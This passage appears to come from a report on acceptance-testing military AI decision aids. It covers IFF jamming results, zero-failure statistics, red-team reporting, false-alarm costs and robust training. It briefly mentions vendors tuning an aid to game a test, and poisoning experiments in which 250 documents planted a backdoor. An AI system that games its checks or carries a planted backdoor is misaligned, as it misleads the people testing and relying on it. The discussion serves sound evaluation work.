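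6. Run 200 hours of normal traffic and count the warnings.
7. Give a crew the tracks that the aid flagged as unreliable, without its recommendation, and record what they decide.

The next table shows invented results for two aids. On clean data, each correctly identifies 96% of friendly aircraft and 96% of missiles, and labels the remaining friendly aircraft "unknown".

| IFF replies missing | Aid A: friend identified | Aid A: friend called hostile | Aid B: friend identified | Aid B: friend called hostile |
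|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| 20% | 93% | 1% | 95% | 1% |
| 40% | 87% | 2% | 94% | 2% |
| 50% | 83% | 2% | 80% | 12% |
| 60% | 78% | 3% | 61% | 30% |
| 80% | 66% | 4% | 38% | 55% |
| 100% | 55% | 5% | 30% | 65% |

A buyer who tested only up to 40% of replies lost would choose B. A's curve falls steadily, and most of the cases it loses are labelled "unknown". B's curve is almost flat up to 40%, then drops 33 percentage points between 40% and 60%, and most of the cases it loses are labelled "hostile". The threat model allows for the loss of half the replies, so B fails at a level of jamming the buyer expects.

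A's caution makes it miss more missiles when IFF fails. Its monitor detects the failure and reduces the weight given to all the evidence, so with every reply missing, A recognises only 88% of the missiles, while B recognises 96%. Unless the test also limits missed missiles, a vendor could pass it with an aid that labelled everything "unknown".

| Measure | Pass mark | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|---|
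| Share of missing replies at which the aid calls more than 5% of friends hostile | Above 50% | Never reached | About 45% |
| Missiles recognised with all replies missing | At least 85% | 88% | 96% |
| Time to alarm, in 95% of runs | 15 seconds | 9 seconds | 41 seconds |
| False warnings in 200 hours | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Flagged friendly aircraft that the crew would engage | 5% | 4% | 11% |
| Time to recover after replies return | 30 seconds | 12 seconds | 95 seconds |

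The crew's results depend partly on the time to alarm. If the jamming starts 60 seconds before the deadline, A's warning leaves them 51 seconds to look at the raw radar picture and B's leaves them 19. B may have given no false warnings because it waits for more evidence before sounding an alarm, which would also make it slower to react to real problems.

All the pass marks are numbers because requirements stated in words can be ambiguous. The US Department of Defense guidebook warns against requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans", because they do not specify whether the standard is the best human or the average one, or whether it applies to typical or worst performance.

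The tester would then repeat the runs with a wrong list of airborne aircraft, and finally let a red team choose when to jam and what else to falsify.

### What 300 clean trials support

Suppose an aid gets through 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A rate of 1% or more is therefore hard to reconcile with the result, and the tester can claim a rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit is

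1 − 0.05^(1/n)

According to *R-BED*, it takes 29 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 10%, 299 for a rate below 1% and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. After n such trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The rule also works for hours, so B's 200 hours without a false warning support a rate below about one in 67 hours. Medical researchers face the same problem with complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

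The limit holds only for conditions drawn in the same way as those in the test, and only if the trials are independent. Small changes in either assumption matter a great deal:

| Test result | Failure rate it supports, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No failures in 300 independent trials | Below 1% |
| No failures, but only 30 trials had a helicopter blocking part of the radar's view | Below 9.5% in that condition |
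| No failures in 30 variations of each of ten recordings, where the recording decides the outcome | Below 26% |
| Nine failures in 300 independent trials | Below about 5.2% |

The last row applies to Aid A with 60% of replies missing. The aid called 3% of friendly aircraft hostile, but this result doesn't quite prove that the true rate is below a 5% limit. A contract should state whether its limits apply to the observed rate or to the upper confidence limit.

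Requiring zero failures can also reject good products. An aid that fails on average once in 1,000 trials, ten times better than the claim requires, would fail at least once in 26% of 300-trial tests. The buyer could instead allow one failure in 473 trials, which supports the same 1% limit, but both sides have to agree on this before testing, because adding trials until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

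Some methods do allow a tester to stop at any time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies one to the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen. The tester places imaginary bets against a claim, here that unseen failures are still common, and can reject the claim and stop once the winnings are large enough. This is useful for language-model aids, which can fail in many ways. But the main guarantee again assumes that test sessions are independent draws from the conditions of actual use.

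A vendor can also tune a product to pass the test, a possibility that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers for zero-failure tests. A vendor could easily avoid missing any missiles in 300 trials by lowering the threshold until the aid raises the alarm for almost anything. The tester should therefore measure missed missiles and false alarms at the same setting, and lock that setting before the trials start.

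Testers measure a safeguard's effect by running one series of trials with it on and another with it off. If 60 of 300 corrupted cases end in a wrong engagement without a monitor and 6 of 300 with it, the monitor appears to prevent 90% of wrong engagements. *R-BED* recommends a more cautious comparison, between the upper limit on the wrong-engagement rate with the monitor (about 3.9%) and the lower limit without it (about 16%). That comparison supports a reduction of roughly three quarters.

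This arithmetic does not hold against an enemy who searches for the worst input. For example, an aid might fail only when a jet approaches from one narrow range of angles while a helicopter is landing, which happens in one approach in 10,000. A random test of 300 approaches would have a 97% chance of missing this failure. An enemy who found it could use it every time, so the 1% limit would not bound the failure rate he causes.

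The buyer should therefore report the red team's effort next to the trial result. A useful entry might read: "The system had no failures in 300 random trials. Four people with the design documents and 5,000 queries found three failures in six weeks. The vendor fixed two, and the team then got past one of the fixes in four days." The last sentence is the most informative because it shows how long a fix lasts against someone trying to beat it.

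### The chemical detector

The US Department of Defense guidebook describes a hypothetical chemical detector that samples the air. If the contract pays only for catching attacks, the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable.

Suppose the detector takes one sample a minute, or 1,440 a day. Version 1 catches 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one sample in 10,000, about once a week. Version 2 catches 99% but gives a false alarm on one sample in 100, about 14 times a day. If each alarm makes a unit wear masks for 20 minutes, version 2's false alarms keep the unit masked for nearly five hours a day.

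The vendor earns more for version 2, even though version 2 may protect fewer people. If soldiers put on their masks for 90% of version 1's alarms but have learned to ignore half of version 2's, they are protected in 86% of attacks with version 1 (0.95 × 0.9) and 50% with version 2 (0.99 × 0.5). In baggage screening, false alarms add work. A scanner that wrongly flags 2% of 10,000 bags a day creates 200 hand searches, which take ten hours at three minutes each.

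Overall accuracy is misleading when attacks are rare, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on almost every sample. The F1 score weights precision and recall equally, but according to the guidebook, commanders on most real missions would not.

Developers need to know how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. If it is 5,000 times as bad, the detector should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an attack is above 1 in 5,001. Commanders have to supply this ratio. They may find it easier to choose from examples, and the guidebook suggests that developers train several trial models with different penalties for the two errors to show which combinations of detection and false-alarm rates are possible. The combination that looks best balanced on a graph may be wrong for the mission.

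An enemy can also exploit the detector's threshold by using harmless smoke to set it off ten times a night, which would exhaust a unit or teach it to ignore the alarm before a real attack. The acceptance test should include a week of deliberate false alarms followed by a real alarm, and testers should count how many soldiers still put on their masks.

### The price of worst-case requirements

Making a model resist attacks usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the position-tracking experiments, the strictest defence tripled the error when nobody attacked. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should not accept this loss of accuracy. They compare an ordinary model, which they assume fails under every attack, with a robust one that is as accurate on attacked inputs as on clean ones.

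If the ordinary model has accuracy A and a share p of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth using only if its accuracy is lower by less than p × A. This rule treats every error as equally serious. For an ordinary model that is right 95% of the time and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, the limit is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be right more than 94.05% of the time.

The researchers assume equal costs only for simplicity and call the assumption unrealistic, because an error that an attacker causes can cost far more. If such an error costs k times as much as an ordinary one, their other assumptions give a largest acceptable loss of

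z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

| Share of inputs attacked | Cost of an attack error compared with an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | The same | 0.95 points |
| 1% | 10 times | 8.7 points |
| 1% | 100 times | 48 points |
| 0.01% | 100 times | 0.94 points |

No crew would use an aid that had lost 48 points, so the third row mainly shows how much the answer depends on two numbers that nobody knows well. The assumptions also favour the robust model. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, and real defences rarely stop every attack.

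Whether robust training is worthwhile also depends on its price. By their account, it can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. Suppose it adds $2 million to the price of a model that will make a million decisions. With attacks on 1% of inputs and a loss of half a percentage point in accuracy, the robust model would prevent 4,500 errors, at about $444 each. That would be far too much for sorting routine messages but very little for identifying aircraft.

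Any contract should also include cheaper alternatives. A digital signature on each training example and its label reveals later tampering. Regular retraining can make an attack out of date before the enemy uses it. Random audits limit how common undetected attacks could be. If experts check 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no attack, fewer than about 1% of decisions involved one, provided that the experts would recognise an attack.

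Two of their judgements transfer badly to defence. They consider attacks that require full knowledge of a model impractical, except where data has been stolen or users can take the product apart. But an enemy can take apart a drone that crashes behind its lines. They also consider poisoning an unrealistic threat for the average company. But an intelligence service has more patience than a fraudster, and the experiments in which 250 documents planted a backdoor weaken the assumption that poisoning needs a large share of the data.

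A defence against one attack can make a system more vulnerable to another. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems* warns that trading performance for resilience may fix one weakness and amplify others. For example, an enemy who jams Aid A's IFF also makes the aid miss more missiles.

For systems whose limits of acceptable error are known, the US Department of Defense guidebook describes a compromise in which developers maximise average performance while keeping the worst performance acceptable. This seems the best basis for a contract. The buyer sets a minimum for worst-case performance on errors that nobody can undo, such as shooting at a friendly jet, and lets vendors that meet it compete on average performance. For errors that somebody can correct the next day, such as a badly sorted supply request, a minimum is probably not worth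 imposing.

The remaining drawback is delay, and the harm it does depends on what the new aid would replace. If crews make 40 serious errors a month with the present method and would make 25 with the aid, holding it back for a three-month search for worst cases leads to 45 more errors. If there is a 10% chance that the search finds a flaw an enemy could use to cause 1,000 errors, it prevents 100 on average and is worth the wait. With a 2% chance, it prevents only 20, and the force would do better to field the aid and keep searching. The force could also approve the aid in stages, letting crews use it for surveillance at once and for engagements only after the red team has finished.
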